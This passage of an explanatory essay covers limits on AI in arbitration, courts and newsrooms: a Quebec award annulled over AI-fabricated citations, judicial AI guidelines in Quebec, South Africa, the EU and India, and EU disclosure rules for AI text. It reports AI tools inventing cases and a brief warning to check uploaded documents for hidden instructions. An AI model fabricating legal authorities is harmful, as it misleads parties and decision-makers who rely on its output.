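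A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows what a workable compromise might look like. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students there planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged a million dollars in computing credits. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event because they feared a flood of poor papers and expected AI companies to take credit for the students' work. Terence Tao and a Caltech professor, Sergei Gukov, got the two sides talking. The students kept the AI but changed the task to finding new proofs of theorems whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand, including one that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. Both companies had withdrawn by the time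 the new format was announced, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao took their place.

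## Arbitration: an award annulled because AI had done the reasoning

In arbitration, the two sides in a dispute agree to let a private individual, called the arbitrator, decide it instead of a court. The arbitrator's ruling, or award, binds both sides, and they usually cannot appeal it. The parties are paying for a particular person's judgment, so who did the reasoning matters more than it does for a formal proof. Mathematicians can accept such a proof without asking who found it, because a computer can check every step.

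On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because he found that the arbitrator had handed over his authority to an AI tool. The case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, is the first of its kind to be publicly reported, according to *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

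### A late claim

Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care, and Quebec's public health network pays for places there. Osman signed two contracts with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec, in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman had declared several places available in the meantime and wanted about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for that period.

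The authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021. Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement under a national agreement that covered the contracts. The association sent one on August 1, 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. When the dispute went to arbitration, the authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss it as too late.

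Osman and the association argued that the 90-day deadline was void. Quebec's Civil Code does not let a contract change the legal time limit for suing, which is three years for breach of contract. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on August 8. He upheld the deadline as a "forfeiture" clause, which ends a right if its holder does not act in time, so he never considered whether the authority owed Osman anything.

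### Five footnotes

Jeanniot supported his legal analysis with five footnotes. Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not An Arbitrator* recounts that lawyers for Osman and the association looked up the sources and repeatedly failed to find them. Canadian judgments have reference numbers that let readers find them quickly, but the numbers in the award led to unrelated cases.

| Source in the award | Point it supposedly supported | What the lawyers found |
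|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Courts must not confuse forfeiture with the legal time limit for suing | Nobody could find the article |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal case between Montreal and a union | Forfeiture clauses are valid if they are clear and reasonable | No such case; the number belongs to another |
| A 2011 Superior Court case involving Yellow Pages | Forfeiture by contract is lawful | No such case; the number belongs to another |
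| A 2002 Court of Appeal case involving a school board | Such a clause does not change the legal time limit | No such case; the number belongs to another |
| A 2018 arbitration award involving the Sainte-Justine hospital | An arbitrator had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract | No such award; a decision with a similar number applied a 30-day limit from the Labour Code |

The award's other citations appeared only where Jeanniot summarised the parties' arguments.

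Much of what the false sources were cited for was plausible. Sheehan agreed that Quebec law distinguishes forfeiture from the time limit for suing. But he thought that only legislation could create a forfeiture, and that Jeanniot had therefore put the 90-day rule in the wrong category. Jeanniot would have done better to cite a real case from 2012, in which the Court of Appeal enforced a contract that gave a builder 120 days to give notice of a claim. The court reasoned that the builder had no right to sue until it gave proper notice, so the notice rule could not shorten the time for suing.

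### Why an arbitrator may not delegate

A Quebec court asked to annul an award may not reconsider whether the arbitrator was right. The Code of Civil Procedure lists the only grounds, and even an award that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands if none of them applies. Osman and the association first argued that the award violated public policy by enforcing the short deadline. Sheehan rejected this because a legal error is not enough and the Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice rule.

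Their second argument relied on article 646(3), which lets a court annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. Santé Québec objected that the article does not mention AI. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties' procedure included a decision by their chosen arbitrator. He gave several reasons why that arbitrator had to decide personally.

The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten names. People choose an arbitrator for experience, expertise and availability, and they lose the benefit of that choice if someone else decides.

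An arbitrator also has to work out the reasons for an award. The Court of Appeal had previously upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons, and remarked that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who lets a program write the reasons does not test their first impression in this way.

Quebec law also requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their opinion. Sheehan warned that entering case details into an AI tool could break this rule because the tool might later reveal them to other users. Some tools keep data private, but even these would defeat the rule's purpose if they supplied the opinion.

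The last principle is an old maxim, "he who decides must hear". A party gets a real hearing only if the person who listens to its arguments also decides the case. Osman's lawyers had half a day to persuade Jeanniot. If an AI tool made the decision, they spent that time arguing before someone who did not decide the case.

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks and translators, and that decision-makers may consult colleagues. Help becomes delegation when a third party takes control of writing the reasons, so that the arbitrator is no longer responsible for them. He applied the same test to software. Santé Québec cited Federal Court rulings that had upheld immigration decisions despite the use of a program called Chinook. Sheehan answered that Chinook only displays an applicant's information more conveniently, and that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer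 had made the decision.

Lawyers who use AI must check its output, and courts punish those who don't, but Sheehan thought the dangers were greater for a decision-maker. He quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who argues that a judicial opinion's authority depends on the deciding court having justified the result itself. Although a lawyer's argument can be sound no matter who wrote it, an arbitrator cannot rescue an award by showing that somebody else could have justified it.

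Sheehan also relied on guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which forbid judges from delegating their decisions to any assistant or computer program, no matter how capable.

One of his supporting arguments is out of date, though the rule against delegation doesn't depend on it. He wrote that computer programs follow a fixed logic towards a predetermined result and so cannot exercise discretion. This describes older software much better than a language model, and a dispute over a 90-day deadline left little room for discretion anyway.

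### From false citations to delegated judgment

There was no direct evidence that Jeanniot had used AI. Santé Québec argued that the court needed to hear from an expert before concluding that he had. Sheehan replied that a civil case need only be proved on the balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers plainly led to other cases. Since the false sources were the only ones supporting the analysis, he concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and abandoned his role of reviewing the result. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* attributes this conclusion to the 100 per cent failure rate, which convinced the court that Jeanniot had used AI as more than an aid.

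Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, quoted by Mayer Brown. He said he wrote the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and did not check them.

This account fits the evidence about as well as Sheehan's does. A tool that invents cases could have produced the same footnotes whether it wrote the whole analysis or only added citations to a finished one. The footnotes therefore show that nobody checked the sources, but they are weak evidence of who reached the conclusion. Sheehan needed to find that AI had done the reasoning because an ordinary legal mistake, such as Jeanniot misreading five real cases without help, would not have been a ground for annulment.

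Even on Jeanniot's account, the tool may have done more than add footnotes. Several paragraphs of the award describe what the invented courts supposedly decided, and those descriptions presumably came from the tool too. An arbitrator who adds authorities to a finished conclusion without reading them also loses the chance to discover that the conclusion is wrong. The finding that Jeanniot failed to review the result therefore holds on either account, but the finding that he delegated the decision is less certain.

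### When an award can survive

Sheehan did not want courts to annul every award that contains a false citation or that an arbitrator drafted with AI. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the arbitration, and how much it affected the award. Minimal use of AI, or use on a minor point, might not justify annulment. He added that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a correct decision despite such a breach, but he did not need to decide that.

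Sheehan thought the breach had probably affected the award significantly, because a closer look at the sources could have made Jeanniot reconsider. That is debatable, since the Court of Appeal's 2012 ruling supported dismissing the claim, and Sheehan had just relied on it to reject the public policy argument. But the court heard that another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same issue, so the outcome was not certain. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim again on the basis of real cases.

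The result might have been different elsewhere. In England, a party that alleges a serious irregularity must also show that it caused substantial injustice, and Mayer Brown expect a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the invented cases. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Courts in other countries could therefore follow Sheehan's reasoning, although most also require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the award.

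### Accurate reasoning and real citations

Suppose an arbitrator gives a model both sides' submissions, asks who should win, and receives a well-argued award with five real citations. The arbitrator confirms that the cases exist and signs. Under Sheehan's principle this is still delegation, because the parties wanted a particular person's judgment and did not get it. But the losing side would also have to show that the breach was serious and affected the result. That would be difficult if the award contained no mistakes, so the award might well survive.

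Wolters Kluwer goes further, arguing that using AI in drafting would not in itself have justified annulment if Jeanniot had verified his sources. That is right if the arbitrator makes the decision and the model helps to express it. It is less convincing if the model chose the winner, because confirming that a case exists is much easier than deciding what follows from it. If verified citations were always enough, an arbitrator could let a model decide the case and still comply with the rule against delegation by checking its sources.

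A losing party would probably never find out that AI had done the reasoning. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. Detection is harder because deliberations are kept secret to protect the arbitrator's independence. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, but an arbitrator who secretly delegated the decision has no reason to record it honestly.

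The Quebec ruling therefore discourages careless delegation much more than careful delegation. Losing parties now have a good reason to look up every case cited in an award. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that practitioners already connect AI with an increase in challenges. Looking up citations will catch fewer arbitrators as legal tools invent fewer cases.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators tries to prevent the problem with a guideline, reproduced in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*. It tells arbitrators to keep their decision-making powers and to avoid giving AI tasks such as legal research or analysis "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions". This rule is broader and stricter than Sheehan's test. Useful legal research could nearly always influence a decision, so the rule, read literally, would exclude most research with AI. Sheehan's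 test is more practical because it allows arbitrators to use the research and still decide, but it depends on what the arbitrator did in private.

### What the parties can agree to

A South African case shows how much consent can matter even when the assistant is human. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award in 1999 as a trainee for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. Milo followed Reynolds's views of the dispute, and Reynolds restructured and edited the draft. The losing company learned of Milo's drafting from an itemised bill and accused Reynolds of delegating the decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled for Reynolds because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

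The American Arbitration Association (AAA) requires both parties' consent to a much more ambitious use of AI. Its AI arbitrator, which Mayer Brown discussed in November 2025, was the first from a major arbitration institution. It handles two-party construction disputes below a set value that can be decided from documents alone, without judging whether a witness is telling the truth. A human reviews the AI's work and finalises the award.

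| Arbitration | Who or what drafted the reasons | Did the parties agree to this? | Did the arbitrator review the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | A trainee, under Reynolds's direction | Yes | Yes, with substantial changes |
| Jeanniot, as the court saw it | An AI tool | No | No |
| Jeanniot, by his own account | Jeanniot, with authorities from an AI tool | No | Not the added authorities |
| AAA | An AI system | Yes | Yes, human review is mandatory |

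Consent removes the main objection in the Quebec case. Article 646(3) protects the procedure the parties chose, so a decision by AI does not breach it if they agreed to one. Arbitration Matters concludes that a court would then have very little basis for annulling the award, and adds that parties may have good reasons to prefer AI, such as cost and speed. The parties can waive the protection because it exists mainly for them. People who sue in court cannot make this choice because they do not select their judge.

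But consent does not make an AI system impartial or its reasoning easier to follow. Arbitration Matters points out that opacity may undermine the autonomy that is supposed to justify using AI, since the parties may not understand what they are accepting. It adds that England's Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, has questioned whether an AI arbitrator would be impartial and independent, while still treating the parties' choice as the guiding principle. The other grounds for annulment also remain, so a party that agreed to an AI arbitrator could still seek annulment if it had no chance to present its case.

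In France only a natural person may act as an arbitrator, and Mayer Brown think a court could annul an award that AI had effectively decided. A court could presumably do so even if the parties had agreed to let AI decide, because the French rule restricts who can be an arbitrator.

Some consent is also only nominal. The government and the association negotiated the national agreement, which set the 90-day deadline, listed the ten arbitrators and bound the association's members. If it had named an AI arbitrator, Osman would have had to accept that along with the other terms. Mayer Brown recommend discussing AI at the start of each dispute instead of when drafting the contract, because the technology changes quickly. Consent is also more meaningful at that point, since both sides know what is at stake and which system they would be using. But a party that benefits from delay can refuse to consent.

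Parties who choose the AAA's system agree to human review as well as a decision by AI. If the reviewer signed the award without reading it, the parties would not have received the procedure they chose, and a court could annul the award on much the same ground as in Quebec. They would again have trouble proving that the reviewer had not read it.

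## Courts: rules that reserve judging to judges

Unlike the parties to an arbitration, people in court cannot choose their judge, so any limit on AI has to come from a rule that covers every judge. By 2026 several legal systems had adopted roughly the same limit, that a judge must decide the case, but they applied it in very different ways. Quebec's courts gave judges a list of tasks, and a South African judge relied on each party's right to a hearing. The European Union regulates the software, and India's Supreme Court cancels judgments that break the limit.

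### Quebec: a list of tasks

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes the decision as a judgment of more than $120 million in a Superior Court commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada rulings. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The province's courts were already working on rules, and the report made the work more urgent, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

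Some judges of the Superior Court of Québec had been using AI without supervision since at least 2024, and the court decided to test it under controlled conditions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised AI tools over 98 days. The tools could revise and translate text, find provisions in the legal codes and check citations, but the court did not allow them to draft judgments or interpret the law. The judges held 893 sessions, 479 with the writing assistant. On 90 test questions, the writing and translation tools scored at least 9.3 out of 10 and the legal research tools between 7.8 and 9.0. The citation tool hallucinated once.

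Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the tools, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. The second finding is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the judges had volunteered and people often don't notice what influences them.

The heads of Quebec's four courts signed joint guidelines on August 31, 2026, which the Cour supérieure du Québec published as *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. No judge may delegate the power to decide, in whole or in part. Judges may consider using generative AI for a few secondary tasks:

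- correcting, rephrasing or translating text that the judge has already written, except draft judgments
- administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning
- putting facts that the judge has already identified into date order
- summarising testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms
- finding information in a specific document that the judge supplies

The guidelines advise against using AI for legal reasoning, weighing evidence, judging whether a witness is credible, choosing the outcome or drafting the reasons for it. They also advise against using it to look up outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have had no chance to contest.

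The guidelines let judges use AI to polish a lecture they have already reasoned out, but not a draft judgment. This exception is easy to miss, and the lawyer Kyla Lee overlooks it when she reads the guidelines as letting judges polish text they have already reasoned out (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*).

The rule on summaries is the hardest on the list to apply. AI may restate what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Suppose a witness testifies for three hours that a driver ran a red light, and mentions once that she had left her glasses at home. A one-page summary has to omit most of her testimony, and if it omits the glasses, the judge may trust her too much even though every sentence in the summary is accurate. The guidelines require judges to check a summary against their notes,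 the recording or the transcript. This would probably catch the omission but, as the guidelines acknowledge, use up much of the time saved.

The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a current case or anything else that the law protects. Before uploading documents from the parties, they should check for hidden instructions that could change how the tool behaves. According to an optional annex, the protected categories cover almost all material from a judge's deliberations. Until the courts provide their own secure tool, a judge who follows the guidelines can do little with AI in a current case.

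The guidelines are presented as recommendations, and most of the restrictions are worded as "should not". Under one stricter clause, judges "must not" use AI if it would determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons. The guidelines set no penalty for breaking even this clause, and as Lee points out, they do not require judges to disclose that they used AI.

The annex suggests that judges write down their own analysis before consulting a tool and keep the record. This would be worth making compulsory, since the record could later show that the judge had reached a view before using the tool.

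When the chief judges announced the guidelines, they said that judging is a profoundly human act that generative AI cannot perform even in part (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026). The guidelines give two main reasons for this, that AI is not accountable to anyone and that it only appears to reason. The second reason is hard to defend now that AI models prove major theorems, but the first is enough to support the rule however capable the models are.

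### South Africa: the right to a hearing

In November 2025 a divorced father asked the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg to let him move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily) refused and ordered that the children stay. The father wanted to appeal, which would have suspended the order, so the mother asked the acting judge to enforce it in the meantime, and he agreed. The father challenged that second ruling before three High Court judges, who decided *FJL v TGO* (2026) on July 31.

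Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the cases that the acting judge had cited. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it. Several of the cases were real but had the wrong reference number. Elsewhere, the acting judge had attributed words from one case to another. He cited one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs, but it does not exist. He wrote in parts of his judgment that the mother's junior lawyer had supplied the references, but both sides agreed that she had not.

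All three judges upheld the order. Two thought it plainly correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered an AI hallucination the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet been heard and she thought it would be improper to question him in private.

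Section 34 of South Africa's Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "in a fair public hearing before a court". Opperman read this as requiring the court to apply law that other people can find and check, which rules out invented cases, and the judgment to reflect the judge's own considered view. She wrote that she would have held that the father's right had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine".

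In her view, judges may use AI for summaries, research, editing and help with drafting if they verify the output and remain responsible for it, but AI may not be the "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". An earlier South African case shows the danger of using AI to verify. Mawson (2026) recounts in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that in January 2025 a judge who could not find a case that lawyers had cited asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the case existed. Newer models make this mistake less often, but the judge could have settled the question by checking a law library.

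The lawyer Dario Milo calls Opperman's judgment the leading discussion in the common law world of judges who delegate decisions to AI (Milo). But its legal force is limited, because the other two judges did not join it and because the passage on section 34 concerns what she would have decided if she had found different facts.

A party can enforce a constitutional right, unlike Quebec's recommendations, but the right gives judges less guidance. In August 2026 a South African judge had to decide whether a bank could repossess a Mercedes. The borrower said that the bank had not counted some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, checked the result, disclosed all this in the judgment and ruled for the bank. Opperman's test seems to allow this, since the judge verified the work. Quebec's guidelines would advise against it, because the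 payments were a disputed fact in a live case. South Africa's judges resolved in July that a policy should state which uses are allowed, but Mawson reports that the policy was still a draft in October.

### The European Union: rules for the software

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. It reserves judging to people in Recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create obligations by themselves.

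The binding part of the Act classes AI tools as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The category also covers tools for arbitration and similar proceedings if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, identifies the relevant law and drafts all or part of a judgment. The Act does not ban such a system, but its supplier has to meet requirements that include making human oversight possible. A European judge could therefore start from an AI draft if national rules allow it, whereas Quebec's guidelines advise against doing so.

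These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that suppliers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated timeline).

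Even after 2027, the Act will not cover everything a judge might do with AI. The classification depends on a system's intended use, so a judge who pastes a case file into a general chatbot may be using a product that its maker never meant for courts. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only improve work that a person has already completed (Mishcon de Reya). A program that corrects the grammar of a finished judgment would probably be exempt. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which are not binding, leave out tools used by lawyers because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court (Cuatrecasas, 2026).

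### India: cancelling the judgment

The Supreme Court of India adopted a much harsher rule on July 2, 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, which Opperman quotes in *FJL v TGO*. It held that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if only an "iota" of such material entered the process. The court set aside a decision of a company law tribunal in Mumbai and sent the case back to be decided again. Supreme Court rulings bind every other court in India.

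The rule is easy to apply, because nobody has to prove who or what did the reasoning, and it gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But much of the harm falls on parties who did nothing wrong. Under the Indian rule, the mother in *FJL v TGO* would have lost an order that three judges considered correct, and her children would have had to wait for a new decision. Justice Sheehan's approach in Quebec is fairer to the winning side, because he considered how serious the breach was before he annulled the arbitration award.

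The Indian rule also does little to stop judges from delegating decisions to AI. If AI decided a case and cited only real precedents, the rule would not apply. The court said that its judgment has no bearing on the rightful use of AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it prevents | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Judges, as a recommendation | AI reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding or drafting reasons | The guidelines set no penalty |
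| Section 34, as Opperman reads it | Courts | A machine as the true decision-maker | A higher court can decide the matter afresh |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Court systems that fail the high-risk requirements | Penalties under the Act |
| Indian Supreme Court | Courts and tribunals | Reliance on hallucinated precedents | The decision has no legal effect, and the case starts again |

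### A judge who cannot be sued

In the United States, someone who believes that a judge let AI decide their case is very unlikely to succeed in suing the judge. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, was getting divorced in Nevada when Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions as frivolous, saying they lacked a heading that the local rules require. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and concluded that AI must have read the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result. This is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

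Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. Judges normally have absolute immunity from such claims, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. This immunity does not cover nonjudicial conduct or conduct in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made wholly by AI is not a judge's act.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on August 12, 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, quotes the test she applied. A court asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function. Because the test depends on the kind of act, immunity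 applies whether the judge or an AI did the reasoning.

Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. She also did not decide whether a judge may use AI in this way (Tom's Hardware, *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*). Phillips may end up worse off, because a magistrate judge ordered him to explain why the court should not declare him a vexatious litigant (US District Court for the District of Nevada, *Order to Show Cause*).

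Immunity protects the judge, but the losing side can still challenge the ruling through an appeal or a writ (an order from a higher court). If AI got the law wrong, an appeal court can correct the error without knowing where it came from. A ruling that is legally sound but that no judge thought about is harder to appeal. In Canada the main precedent is *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not decided the issues independently.

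Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. *Cojocaru* suggests otherwise, at least when the only evidence is that AI supplied some of the wording. If a judge can adopt text written by one party's lawyers and still be presumed to have thought about it, the same presumption should apply to text from a program that has no stake in the case.

The other remedy is a disciplinary complaint, which can punish the judge but does not change the outcome of the case. Opperman sent her judgment to South Africa's Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, and asked it to investigate the acting judge. The commission that handles complaints against judges has no clear way to sanction an acting judge whose term has ended. Courts can stop appointing the person, but that puts no finding on the public record.

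Both remedies depend on the losing side's lawyers noticing that something went wrong, and Lee observes that here too the only reliable sign is a false citation. If they notice after the deadline for an appeal, the ruling will usually bind their client even if it is wrong, as happened to the Holmes family. A duty to disclose AI use would help litigants more than a right to sue. The borrower in the Mercedes case, for instance, knows that ChatGPT did the reconciliation, so he can check the sums and raise any error on appeal.

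### The case for letting AI do more

Reserving a task for people leads to worse results if machines do it better. In the experiment by Eric Posner and collaborators, AI models were more accurate and consistent than human judges on a question of which jurisdiction's law applied. Inconsistency is unfair because two people with identical claims can get different results depending on which judge they draw. Chief Justice John Roberts has predicted that AI will significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts, though human judges "will be around for a while" (quoted in Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026, *JudgeGPT*). The law professor Lawrence Lessig objects to shaming people for using AI, and in December 2026 he extended that objection to AI-written judicial opinions (Lessig, 2026, *Against AI-Shaming v2*).

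Delay is another reason to let AI do more. Lee, who supports the Quebec guidelines, describes courts with too few judges and too many cases, and a technology that could cut drafting from four hours to forty minutes. At that rate, a judge who writes 100 such decisions a year would save about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, before any time spent on checking. Some rulings are of little use if they come late. The boy in *FJL v TGO* was in his last year of primary school, so a decision after that year would have been useless to him. Lee replies that governments should deal with the workload by paying for more judges and staff. That may be the best solution, but people with cases before the courts now cannot wait for it.

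The argument from delay is strongest against the parts of a rule that protect little. Quebec's judges used the writing assistant far more than any other tool in the pilot, yet the guidelines do not let AI correct the language of a draft judgment. The main reason seems to be secrecy, because drafts are also on the list of things judges should not give to an AI tool. Once the courts have a secure tool of their own, they should probably drop this restriction for drafts in which the judge has already worked out the reasons.

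It does not follow that AI should decide cases, because trial judges spend much of their time establishing the facts, whereas a problem about which law applies comes with its facts already written down. In *FJL v TGO*, the acting judge had to work out whether the father could no longer afford the private school or had engineered the loss of his children's places there. The father pleaded hardship but had not fully disclosed his finances, and when he launched the case he was boarding a business-class flight to Europe to watch a rugby match. Weighing such evidence is a different skill from applying a rule to agreed facts, so we can learn little about it from an experiment on applying rules.

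Accuracy is also hard to define when the law leaves room for more than one answer. In *FJL v TGO* the mother had to prove "exceptional circumstances". Justice Wright took this to mean circumstances important enough to the children, however common. Opperman found the circumstances exceptional because of how the father had brought them about. They reached the same result for different reasons, and no answer key could show which of them a model should have matched.

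Afrouzi makes a more fundamental objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if AI perfectly predicted what a good judge would decide, Afrouzi argues, the prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, and a valid decision has to rest on reasons. The argument is more convincing as a claim about who endorses the reasons than as a claim about what AI can write. AI models now produce mathematical proofs whose reasons are valid however the model found them, and a legal argument could be sound in the same way. But a losing party is entitled to know that the person with the power to decide was actually persuaded by the reasons given.

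An experiment of this kind also cannot show whether people would accept a machine's rulings, because nobody lost a home or custody of a child as a result of the answers. The father in *FJL v TGO* lost before the acting judge and then before three more judges, and he still had an application pending in the Supreme Court of Appeal. Courts depend on people like him eventually complying with a decision that they think is wrong. Whether they would comply as readily with an AI ruling has to be tested separately from the models' accuracy.

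Courts could test AI models themselves. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the most capable models. The paper begins with an informal test by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate, though Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. In a court-run environment, judges could set harder tests, such as giving a model the full record of a finished trial, including contradictory testimony, and comparing its findings of fact with those that survived appeal.

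## Newsrooms: editorial responsibility for AI text

Existing rules on AI in newsrooms build on the responsibility that news organisations already have for whatever they publish. A state can reserve judging for judges because it decides who becomes a judge, but in most democracies anyone may publish news, so there is no closed profession to reserve journalism for.

### Who answers for a news report

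If a newspaper reports that a mayor took a bribe, the reporter answers to the editor for the facts, and the editor answers to the publisher, usually a company, for the decision to run the story. If the story is false, the newspaper can print a correction, and the reporter or editor may lose their job. The mayor can also sue for defamation, which is roughly the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

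In England, a mayor accused of wrongdoing in an article can sue the author, the editor and the publisher, and if they argue that the accusation is true, they have to prove it. American law gives the press more protection. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness.

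A newspaper that repeats someone else's false accusation is generally as liable as if it had made the accusation itself, so attributing the sentence to an AI model should not protect it. The company behind the model is harder to sue. In 2023 ChatGPT produced text for the journalist Fred Riehl falsely stating that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and Riehl had not believed the claim. If Riehl had published it, Walters would probably have had a much better case against him.

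American defamation law treats a publisher as reckless if it had serious doubts about a statement and ran it anyway. Oddly, this standard can protect an editor who publishes AI text without reading it. An editor who reads a dubious AI sentence about the mayor and publishes it has knowingly taken a risk, but one who never opened the file had no doubts about its contents. A court could decide that publishing unread AI text is itself reckless, but the mayor would first have to persuade it. Defamation law also doesn't cover errors that harm nobody's reputation, such as the wrong date for an election.

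### Article 50(4): review the text or label it

The EU's AI Act covers those errors too, because it applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI professionally must disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

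The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The amendment that postponed the Act's requirements for court software did not change this date. It also delayed a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output until December 2, but only for systems already on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

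Under Article 50(4), a publisher must disclose that a text is AI-generated unless somebody has checked it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense if readers care more about whether they can rely on a report than about how it was written. But it also means that readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article is entirely human work or an AI draft that an editor approved.

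A newspaper can easily meet the condition about responsibility because its publisher already answers for everything it prints. The responsible party can be a company, so no individual has to put their name to the text. Whether a newspaper qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a review.

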